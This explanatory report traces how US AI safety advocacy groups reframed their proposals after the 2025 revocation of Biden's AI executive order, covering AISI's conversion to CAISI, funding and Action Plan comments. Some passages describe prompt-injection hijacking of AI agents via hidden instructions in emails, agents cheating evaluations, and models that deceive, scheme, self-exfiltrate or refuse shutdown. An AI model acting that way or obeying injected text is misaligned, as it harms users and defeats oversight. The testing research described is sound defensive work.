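# How AI safety policy organizations repositioned after the 2025 shift in US AI policy

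## What changed in US AI policy in 2025, and which organizations it affected

AI safety policy organizations are think tanks and advocacy groups concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Several of the American ones opened only in 2023, and at first the federal government accepted part of their case. President Joe Biden had ordered the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to report to the Commerce Department, which had also set up a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test such models. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order and made American dominance the aim of federal AI policy.

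The groups then had to choose what to keep asking for and how to argue for it. A group could restate an old proposal in words the new administration might accept, or slide into diluting it by weakening or giving up its substance. To tell the two apart, readers need to know something about what the old policy contained and where each group stood when that policy ended.

### The Biden order

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Much of it concerns workers, discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The most important part for safety groups was section 4.2, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's duties in national defense, to have the Commerce Department collect information from the companies building the strongest models.

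The order called these "dual-use foundation models". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". These risks are close to what safety groups mean by catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

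A company that had such a model, or planned one, had to tell the government about its training runs and how it secured them. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), how it guarded them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance for these tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real events, and self-replication.

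In the interim, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days. Cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained large models on American machines.

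All of this gave the government little beyond information. Section 4.2 did not require a model to reach a set score in pre-deployment testing (the evaluation of a model for dangerous capabilities before its release), and it did not give any official the power to hold back a release.

### Revocation and replacement

Trump revoked the AI order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025. *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 78 Biden-era actions to cancel. The AI order appears in the last third of the list, between a directive on vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The preamble attacks diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI. A separate clause told the National Security Advisor to review all of Biden's national security memorandums.

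Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179. The order (Federal Register, 2025) describes the old AI policies as barriers to innovation and makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which the White House published in July. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed that policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise two memoranda on the government's use of AI.

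The new order uses the word "safe" only when it cites the title of the old one. But national security is one of its three purposes, which gave safety groups a purpose they could still appeal to. Security framing presents AI risks as threats to national security, such as weapons, cyberattacks, espionage and foreign adversaries. Race framing presents AI policy as a contest that the United States must win against China. Both fit the order's statement of policy far better than responsible development did.

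### What depended on the old order

Within days, Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, which sorted the federal programs by how much they had relied on Biden's executive order. The two reporting schemes had relied on it most. Commerce had proposed a rule for cloud companies in January 2024 and one for model developers that September, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing either. Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped both. The rule for developers already had poor prospects because some Republicans in Congress had objected to using the Defense Production Act to require reporting.

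The OMB memoranda were also at risk because they restricted federal use of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. The document that established a pilot program lending computing power to academic researchers was revoked, though Americans for Responsible Innovation expected existing projects to continue into 2026.

AISI survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up inside NIST under its own older powers. Many people thought the order had created AISI, because the Biden administration announced it one day after the order. The voluntary commitments on testing and information-sharing that sixteen AI companies had made also survived, as did the guidance that NIST had already published. Bills in state legislatures and in Congress had never depended on the order.

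Therefore, only proposals for the executive branch to compel companies to disclose information lost their legal basis. Those that relied on statute, state law or a company's consent were legally unaffected. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged that the repeal's "immediate impact is limited", which was legally correct. It also warned that AISI had lost its underlying justification and would face intense scrutiny.

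### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance signaled the political shift on February 11, 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, part of a series that began in Britain in 2023 as a meeting on AI safety. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," Vance said, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He was there to talk about "AI opportunity". He promised that American AI would remain the world's gold standard, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, rejected ideological bias in AI systems and pledged a "pro-worker" path. He also argued that restricting AI would unfairly benefit the companies already on top.

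People remembered Vance's line that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He also said this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*), but few people quoted that qualification. The United States did not join the more than 60 nations that signed a joint statement (Associated Press, 2025).

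In *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), Chatham House had predicted a vacuum in global leadership on AI safety and urged Britain and the European Union to fill it. Britain had founded the world's first AI safety institute (UK AISI), but it too changed its language that month, renaming the body the AI Security Institute. In late April, Axios wrote that the focus on AI safety was "all but dead in D.C." That was a fair description of the mood, though it would not stay true for all of Trump's term.

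### The organizations, their legal forms and their money

US tax law limits what each of these groups may do. A 501(c)(3) is a charity that may lobby only to a limited extent, and its donors can deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may lobby freely, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it acts independently of candidates.

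| Organization | Legal form | Main product | Position at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) | Project of a 501(c)(3) | Research and briefings for officials | Reduce frontier AI risks through standards, oversight of computing power and international governance |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | 501(c)(4) | Policy advocacy | Keep AISI; regulate according to risk while keeping America's lead |
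| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | 501(c)(3) | Research and public advocacy | Reduce "societal-scale risks" |
| CAIS Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Lobbying | Safety rules for the largest models, including at state level |
| Center for AI Policy (CAIP) | 501(c)(4) | Draft legislation and lobbying | Give government the capacity to stop unsafe projects |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 501(c)(3) | Campaigns and grants | Slow the most powerful systems; it ran the 2023 "pause" letter |
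| Encode | 501(c)(4) | Lobbying and coalitions, with roots in student chapters | Frontier safety bills alongside older work on bias and misinformation |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 501(c)(3) | Public communication and governance research | Stop frontier AI development worldwide |

An organization's legal form affects both its advocacy and its funding. In late 2024, a member of MIRI's communications team told the forum user Roko that being a 501(c)(3) charity restricted MIRI's work in Washington. CAIS addresses this problem by pairing a charity with a lobbying arm. The Center for AI Policy's donation page told donors that its 501(c)(4) status brought "a bigger influence on policy" but meant their donations were not tax-deductible. Still, legal form is only a rough guide to how political a group is. In a discussion under *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post addressed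 to donors, one commenter pointed out that MIRI and others do advocacy as charities. Its author agreed, but held that the form still matters to donors because it indicates who else will fund a group.

Super PACs must also name their donors, while 501(c)(4)s need not, so donors can stay anonymous by giving to a 501(c)(4) that passes the money to a super PAC. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, the AI politics newsletter Transformer criticized the safety group Public First Action for moving at least $5.5 million this way. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds several of the groups in the table.

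Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the most prominent funder in this field. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the organization was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article raised the suspicion that this network crowded out other concerns and helped the leading AI companies. That suspicion extended to other groups with the same funder, which may be one reason they stress their independence. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists Coefficient Giving and the Omidyar Network among its supporters in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* and rules out money from for-profit corporations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy states the same rule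 in *Governance*.

The grants were large for organizations of this kind. Open Philanthropy recorded $3 million over two years for ARI in *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. Good Ventures recorded grants to IAPS of $3.0 million in January 2024 (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, 2024) and $11.5 million over two years in April 2025 (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, 2025). The second grant came three months after the revocation, so this donor was still funding policy research after the change in Washington. CAIP had no such backer. It had started with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and by June 2025 it had laid off most of its staff for lack of funds.

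Two other wealthy donors support these organizations. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, sits on FLI's board and gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports IAPS and Encode. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a gift to FLI in 2021 that Longterm Wiki values at $665.8 million. In *Finances*, the Future of Life Institute reports spending $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants, and using Buterin's gift to cover the gap between its income and spending. Encode lists FLI among its funders. MIRI had about two years of reserves when it published its year-end update (MIRI, 2024), so both it and FLI could keep operating for a while even if they were unpopular in Washington.

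*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave MIRI's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development "before it is too late". The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had been nearly as blunt at its founding, when it announced that it would be "explicit about extinction risk" with policymakers and that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe development for several years.

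Other groups have changed how they describe themselves. In mid-2024, EFF's *Encode Justice NC* described Encode, then called Encode Justice, as a movement of over 1,000 students facing algorithmic bias, misinformation and democratic erosion. Encode's site now opens with bioweapons, harm to children, loss of liberties and AI that escapes human control. Part of this change predates Trump's return to office, since InfluenceWatch reports that Encode Justice and the CAIS Action Fund both supported California's 2024 AI safety bill, SB 1047.

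The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has also changed how it describes its work. Its 2023 tax filing, as summarized by Cause IQ, listed its aim as policies that reduce "societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence". By mid-2026 it described itself as working to "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and to guard against national security threats, combining race and security framing in one sentence. The two texts are three years apart, so they do not prove that the change came after January 2025.

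### What the groups expected

On November 7, 2024, two days after the election, CAIP published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration*. It predicted that Trump would repeal the Biden order and that a hasty repeal could disrupt or end AISI's pre-deployment testing. Voluntary promises by companies might then become the main form of governance. CAIP expected states and foreign governments to regulate more as the federal government regulated less, leaving companies with a patchwork of rules that might cost them more in total than a federal standard. It also expected national security and competition with China to dominate the debate.

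Most of this came true. The repeal took one day, and Encode now counts frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois among its successes. CAIP did not foresee that Republicans would respond to the patchwork of state laws with federal preemption, which overrides state law on the same matter. The first attempt was a moratorium, proposed in 2025, that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

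CAIP also misjudged Elon Musk, who had endorsed SB 1047, by singling him out as the important exception among Trump's technology allies. By April 2025, Axios was reporting that Musk's cost-cutting office, DOGE, had gutted NIST, and AISI in particular.

### Federal turns, 2023 to 2026

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes it.
- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and orders an AI Action Plan.
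- **February 11, 2025:** Vance speaks in Paris, and the United States stays out of the summit statement.
- **May 2025:** Trump signs the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes deepfake pornography a federal crime.
- **June 2025:** The Commerce Department renames AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **July 1, 2025:** The Senate strikes the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
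- **July 23, 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs a new executive order on AI, as federal oversight of frontier models partly returns.

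## The defence of the US AI Safety Institute

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) survived the revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI, but no statute authorized it, so a commerce secretary could rename or close it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had tried to fix that weakness before the 2024 election by asking Congress to establish the institute in law.

### The coalition of 2024

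In October 2024 more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities urged Congress to authorize AISI before the end of the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) led the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. In ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, argued for the standards and testing "that underpin AI safety and resiliency". ITI's president, Jason Oxman, warned that the country could "get left behind in the global AI race", so the coalition was already describing AI as a race while Biden was still president.

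Two bills would have done what the letter asked, and each had passed its committee. The House bill, from California Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte, would have renamed AISI the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability but still had it evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists ARI and CAIP among the bill's endorsers, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Even CAIP, which spoke openly about extinction, was willing to accept a name without "safety" if the testing continued.

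Neither bill became law. Sen. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked the Senate version, arguing that it would help the Biden administration over-regulate AI. A spokesperson for Cruz later told Axios (2025) that AISI rested on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe.'" The Senate bill's Republican sponsor, Todd Young of Indiana, was willing to change the institute's name or the bill's text to win support. By late February 2025, Young was holding the bill back until the White House made its plans clear.

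### How many people AISI lost

ARI, CAIP, Encode, FLI and the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, endorsed Howard Lutnick's nomination as commerce secretary in a letter that Axios (2025) published on February 4. They praised his support for export controls and for standard-setting at NIST, AISI's parent agency.

Two weeks later, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. Axios wrote that the cuts meant AISI "is gutted", but its breakdown gave no figure for AISI. The institute was vulnerable because it was new, and most of its staff were still on probation, typically a federal employee's first year, when dismissal is easiest. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans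 Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported on the same day that officials had not settled the final number.

On March 3 the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST, 42 of them in the CHIPS offices. Axios (2025) reported that "no technical staff were included", and in February it had described everyone at AISI as having technical expertise. Together, the two reports imply that AISI lost nobody in that round. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) also reported on March 4 that the office had "so far been spared".

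In April, Axios nevertheless described AISI as gutted, but in late May it wrote that the institute had narrowly dodged major cuts, which fits the March figures better. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that no AISI staff were fired. The institute did lose its director, Elizabeth Kelly, who announced her departure in early February, before the planned cuts became public. The reports give no figure for other resignations.

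### The arguments for keeping it

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) responded on the day news of the layoffs broke. In *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), executive director Jason Green-Lowe said the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to spot nuclear and biological risks from AI. He argued that the layoffs would save a trivial amount of money while doing immense harm to national security. He also said a rule aimed at probationary staff would hit AISI so hard because the government had only recently started this work, and most of its experts were therefore recent hires from the private sector.

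Green-Lowe then appealed to Elon Musk, whose DOGE team was driving the cuts. Musk had just bid $97 billion for OpenAI, promising to make it "safety-focused" again, and Green-Lowe asked him to apply the same concern to NIST. Musk's company xAI had also signed a testing agreement with AISI under Biden, though neither side had announced it.

Carson called cuts to the agency behind American AI leadership "a gift to China" (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). House Science Committee Democrats (2025) similarly told NIST's acting director that China would fill any vacuum the agency left in international standard-setting. They also argued that Congress had appropriated the money for staff salaries and the executive could not simply decline to spend it, a legal objection the safety groups had not stressed.

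"A gift to China" was a weak argument for AISI in particular, because Carson was talking about NIST as a whole, and the point about standards concerned work that NIST had done long before it had an AI safety institute. CAIP's argument was more persuasive because it described what the government would lose if this one office closed. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, challenged the administration's reasoning directly, saying that eliminating AISI "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

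By March the groups were tailoring their arguments to the Trump administration. ARI and CAIP joined six technology and industry groups in a letter to Lutnick, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025). The signatories credited Trump's first term with starting NIST's AI work and accepted "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". They defended NIST for two pages without naming AISI. However, Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) reported that ARI had written separately to Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, the week before to support AISI by name. IAPS suggested a replacement body in its advice on the AI Action Plan.

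The campaign's effect is unclear. Axios attributed AISI's survival to pushback from Congress, support from the technology industry and the technical skills of the staff. The 2024 coalition had sought support from both Congress and industry, and Republican senators including Young, Mike Rounds and Jerry Moran objected to gutting the agency. But if officials had decided to spare technical staff across NIST, AISI might have survived without the campaign's letters.

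The China argument may have mattered more for what AISI became. That spring, according to the House Select Committee on China, lawmakers urged Lutnick to use the institute to confront the threat from Chinese AI and to help the government understand and predict China's progress. The request gave the administration a reason to keep the office and a new job for it.

### The mandate of June 2025

At the end of May the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release under which the institute would keep largely the same duties. On June 3 Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had long been used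 as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The criticism did not fit AISI well, because it had no power to regulate and tested models only with their developers' consent.

*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) summarizes AISI's founding aims as developing standard metrics for frontier AI, coordinating with other countries on reducing risk, and advancing the science of safety testing. A Biden national security memorandum had also made AISI the main federal contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The table shows these duties beside Lutnick's list.

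| Matter | AISI | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of American models | Voluntary, before and after release | Voluntary, with no stage specified | Kept |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risk | Joint work with security agencies | Evaluations of these "demonstrable risks" | Kept, as the main focus |
| Guidelines and metrics | For the safety of frontier AI | For the security of AI systems | Narrowed |
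| Foreign models | Not a founding aim | Tests of adversaries' systems for capabilities, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| Foreign governments | Cooperation on reducing risk | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Reversed |
| Academia and civil society | Partners in the work | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Science of AI safety | Central aim | Not mentioned | Dropped |

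Much of the security work in the table predates Trump's second term. In 2024, AISI set up an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI kept and enlarged. NIST counted more than ten participating agencies by May 2026.

For groups concerned with catastrophic risk, the most serious omission is loss of human control. Lutnick's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only as something to look for in adversaries' systems. The words "such as" before his examples leave room for other dangers, but "demonstrable" could still exclude them, depending on how much evidence officials require.

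The center's mandate has stayed nearly the same despite its change of name. By late 2026, the six tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* were almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Welcome and objections

ARI treated the announcement as a success. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Carson called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He took the focus on security and model evaluation as a sign that the administration understood that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". He thought lawmakers still needed to give CAISI enough resources and authority. He did not mention the reversal on foreign cooperation.

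Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, thought the US AI Safety Institute's core mission had changed. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) objected that a body meant to work with academia and civil society would now serve industry as its "primary point of contact". She expected research on bias and discrimination to suffer because governments do not see these harms as threats to the nation. She also doubted that the international network of AI safety institutes could function if its American member wanted to dominate it, which she called "capture" in place of collaboration.

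Oduro acknowledged that part of this criticism also applies to the old AISI. At its first public workshop, in November 2023, she asked for all the working groups to address civil society's concerns. Organizers did not adopt the proposal and later turned the Society and Technology group into one on Safety and Security. The phrase about a primary point of contact also has a precedent in the Biden-era memorandum that gave AISI that role with AI developers. Her objection about foreign policy is harder to answer, because Lutnick did replace a duty to cooperate with a duty to resist regulation.

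Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at Harvard Kennedy School, and two Harvard students argued that security work is measurable but may be narrow, whereas a commitment to safety covers long-term risks and harms across society. They noted that OpenAI had asked in March for AISI to become a "front door" to government, and they saw CAISI moving toward what such companies wanted. They also complained that the administration had ignored the public. In their analysis of 10,068 comments on the AI Action Plan, close to 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41 percent of Big Tech submissions favored acceleration.

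Because people chose whether to comment, these percentages reflect the views of organized civil society rather than those of the public. They also imply that most Big Tech submissions did not favor acceleration, which complicates the picture of two opposed camps. On the practical question, the critics were close to ARI. Carvão had already called in June for Congress to authorize and fund CAISI permanently, though with a mission that reflected a wider range of views. The critics and ARI differed over whether to make Lutnick's mandate permanent.

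### What CAISI did with the mandate

CAISI's record up to spring 2026 supports Carson on testing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) described joint work with the UK AISI to find security flaws in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. Both companies made improvements as a result. So cooperation with at least one foreign government continued, even if Lutnick's statement implied otherwise.

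In March 2026, NIST told its advisory committee that CAISI had agreements with three frontier developers (NIST, 2026). The agreements gave CAISI access to models before and after release, and waived the companies' terms of service so that CAISI staff could try to break through safeguards. NIST also said that CAISI was testing models for dangerous abilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology, and had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including one on how far the models advanced Communist Party narratives.

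In another project, the staff studied the hijacking of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. An attacker can turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. The staff built a replica of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They published the first results in January 2025, when the body was still AISI. Because a fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, they later added a program that keeps refining its attacks by evolutionary search. Chinese models were much more vulnerable to its attacks than American ones.

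CAISI also published research on agents that cheat on evaluations to raise their scores. Such cheating makes it hard to certify a system as safe, which matters to people who fear losing control of AI. Some safety research thus continued at CAISI, although it fell outside the five focus areas the center listed that March, which all concerned adoption, security, competition with China and the international market for American AI.

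CAISI had few staff for this work. The Institute for Progress put its fiscal year 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The think tank estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigned it, and $26 million for a minimal version. The White House requested $27 million for 2027.

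Estimates of how much larger the UK AISI is than CAISI vary. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Sen. Todd Young's office, the Software & Information Industry Association said the UK institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave figures of more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. If the trade association left out the loan, that would explain most of the gap between the two funding estimates, but not the gap between the staff estimates.

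CAISI had survived for over a year by making itself useful to the Trump administration. But in April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

### The return of the authorization bill

On February 26, 2026, Young and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, the Senate bill that Cruz had stopped. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them as sponsors, MeriTalk reported. The bill would write CAISI into law, have it develop voluntary standards, and create AI test sites at the national laboratories. It would not require any developer to submit a model.

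ARI still wanted a statute and backed the bill again, but it changed its language. In 2024 Carson had asked Congress to protect testing for "AI safety and resiliency". In 2026 he praised a bill that would keep the United States "at the forefront of the global AI race", and his published endorsement did not mention safety or risk. Another supporter quoted by Young's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, did mention safety, commending the bill's consortium on "AI safety best practices".

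By this point the center had supporters well outside the original coalition. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wanted Congress to authorize CAISI, increase its budget and protect its mission "against political turnover". In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would make the center permanent and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. That is less than the White House had requested for 2027, because a House rule barred the committee from authorizing more. As of September, PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* still listed Young's Senate bill as only introduced.

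## What safety organizations asked of the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan that Trump had ordered the month before. Safety groups responded over the same five weeks, and the government later published the responses. They are the most direct evidence of how the groups spoke to the new administration.

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) requested "priority actions" for the plan by March 15. The plan was meant to enhance America's "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, according to NITRD (2025), the federal office that collected the comments with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Groups that wanted requirements therefore had to explain how these would support that dominance, or at least why they would not hamper companies. Some of the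 groups' new language responded to this wording and does not necessarily reflect a change in their views.

### Four answers to one question

IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) and the comment from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) are both dated March 14. The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) came out on March 11. The fourth document in the table is MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*.

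| | IAPS | ARI | CAIP | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Theft, sabotage and AI attacks by foreign adversaries | Biological and cyber weapons in the hands of terrorists or hostile states | Insecure AI that fails, deceives or escapes control; misuse by terrorists | Existential risk to humanity |
| Role of China | A rival about six months behind, to be denied chips | A rival in chips and in research on reliability | Not named in the summary, which asks for tighter chip controls | A government to coordinate with, while the US keeps its lead |
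| Institution | An "AI Center of Excellence" inside NIST | A stronger AISI | Outside auditors who inform the security agencies | More government capacity |
| Binding or voluntary | Voluntary testing; binding rules on chips and cloud sales to China | Mostly voluntary, but binding on government contractors | Mandatory audits | Restrictions on the spread of dangerous AI |
| Extinction or loss of control | Neither term, but tests for deception and scheming | One mention of "human control" | Loss of control that could kill millions | Extinction, by name |

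IAPS and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) both described dangers from hostile people. IAPS warned of weaponized AI, stolen models and supply chain tampering. ARI placed the most plausible catastrophic risks "over the next four years" in biology and cybersecurity. That horizon, the length of a presidential term, allowed ARI to leave out slower dangers without denying them. ARI arranged its 26 recommendations under the three aims of Trump's order, with nine under national security. Many of the others covered subjects such as drug discovery, battery chemistry and building permits.

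Loss of control appears in these two comments, but it is harder to find. IAPS asked NIST to extend its evaluation standards beyond cyberattacks and weapons to "model deception, scheming, and situational awareness", collusion between AI agents, and the ability to automate AI research. A table of research priorities includes preventing "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers. An AI system would need these abilities to escape its developer's control. IAPS kept the concern but moved it into technical passages deep in the document, and the executive summary is mainly about China, chips and standards.

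The Center for AI Policy raised the same concern on the first page of its submission. It called today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable" and extended "insecure" to cover models that deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down. It also quoted a former OpenAI researcher on the chance of "a robot rebellion". Even so, its summary described a disaster that could kill millions, although the group had promised at its founding to be explicit about extinction.

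The move from "safety" to "security" made it harder to describe an AI system that is very effective at pursuing aims its makers did not choose. "Security" normally implies an attacker, and "reliability", the other favored word in these comments, implies a product that fails to work. Groups worried about such systems had to use the new words more broadly, as CAIP did with "security", or mention the concern only as an item in a list of evaluations.

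MIRI's summary still refers to extinction, the danger its chief executive raised with senators in November 2023. *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) described the challenges "humanity faces" in the transition to AI smarter than people. But MIRI also wrote that its recommendations would improve American policy "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk". They included maintaining US technological leadership, which is odd because MIRI was trying to end the contest for leadership altogether. The summary does not include a worldwide halt, the objective in MIRI's 2024 strategy.

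### Who would have to comply

The four groups also differed on how much to require of companies. IAPS wanted a single federal contact to arrange voluntary testing of models, and reserved binding rules for chip exports and for cloud companies with Chinese customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation took a middle position, proposing requirements tied to government contracts. Any company that built state-of-the-art models and took federal money would have to demonstrate strong safeguards against helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. Companies with defense contracts would also have to let intelligence agencies try to break into their systems. These requirements needed no new law, but a developer could avoid them by not selling to the government.

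Only the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked for compulsory inspection of the models themselves. Its summary for the White House urged the administration to "introduce" third-party national security audits as its number one priority in AI policy. The word "mandatory" appeared a day later in CAIP's press release, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025).

Other groups varied their words by audience too. ARI's press statement, reported in MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Administration to Pursue Proactive AI Agenda*, listed "AI risk" first among the subjects of its comment, although the comment itself opens with the benefits of AI. On its website, IAPS said in *Shaping America's AI Future* that its proposals would help America reach "the AI golden age", a phrase in the president's style. The comments are therefore better evidence of how the groups chose to address this White House than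 of what their staff believed.

An organization could also make strong demands in the administration's language. The Future of Life Institute asked for a mandatory off-switch on all advanced AI systems and presented loss of control as a threat to the presidency. The off-switch would have put a heavier burden on companies than anything in Biden's order. The campaign group ControlAI still wrote of extinction in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025).

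The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, changed its vocabulary the most. Its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* is based on nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness. These three principles come from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by the center's founder Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The fund spoke of staying ahead "in the race to build a world-changing technology" and wanted the United States to develop offensive cyber capabilities to deter rivals from dangerous AI projects. It was therefore combining race and security language by early 2025.

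The fund suggested that AISI might turn to enforcing export controls, which would have left no obvious body responsible for testing American models. But it also asked, under "deterrence", for stronger reporting requirements on frontier developers. Trump had just revoked a similar requirement, and the fund was asking him to restore it as a way to deal with foreign rivals.

### Old requests in new forms

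Several of the March requests have a history, and it shows more clearly than the vocabulary what each group was prepared to give up.

| Group | Request in March 2025 | Earlier position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Feasibility study of location checks for AI chips, and a pilot chip registry | *Location Verification for AI Chips*, April 2024 | Restated |
| IAPS | Procedures for reporting dangerous capabilities and responding to them | *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, June 2024 | Restated |
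| IAPS | Guidance to help companies encourage outside testing | Outside testers should get enough access, independence and resources | Narrowed |
| IAPS | AI Center of Excellence | AISI already did most of this work | New name for old functions |
| ARI | Money and authority for AISI | Coalition letter on NIST's AI funding, April 2024 | Restated |
| ARI | None | Congress should establish AISI in law, October 2024 | Dropped |
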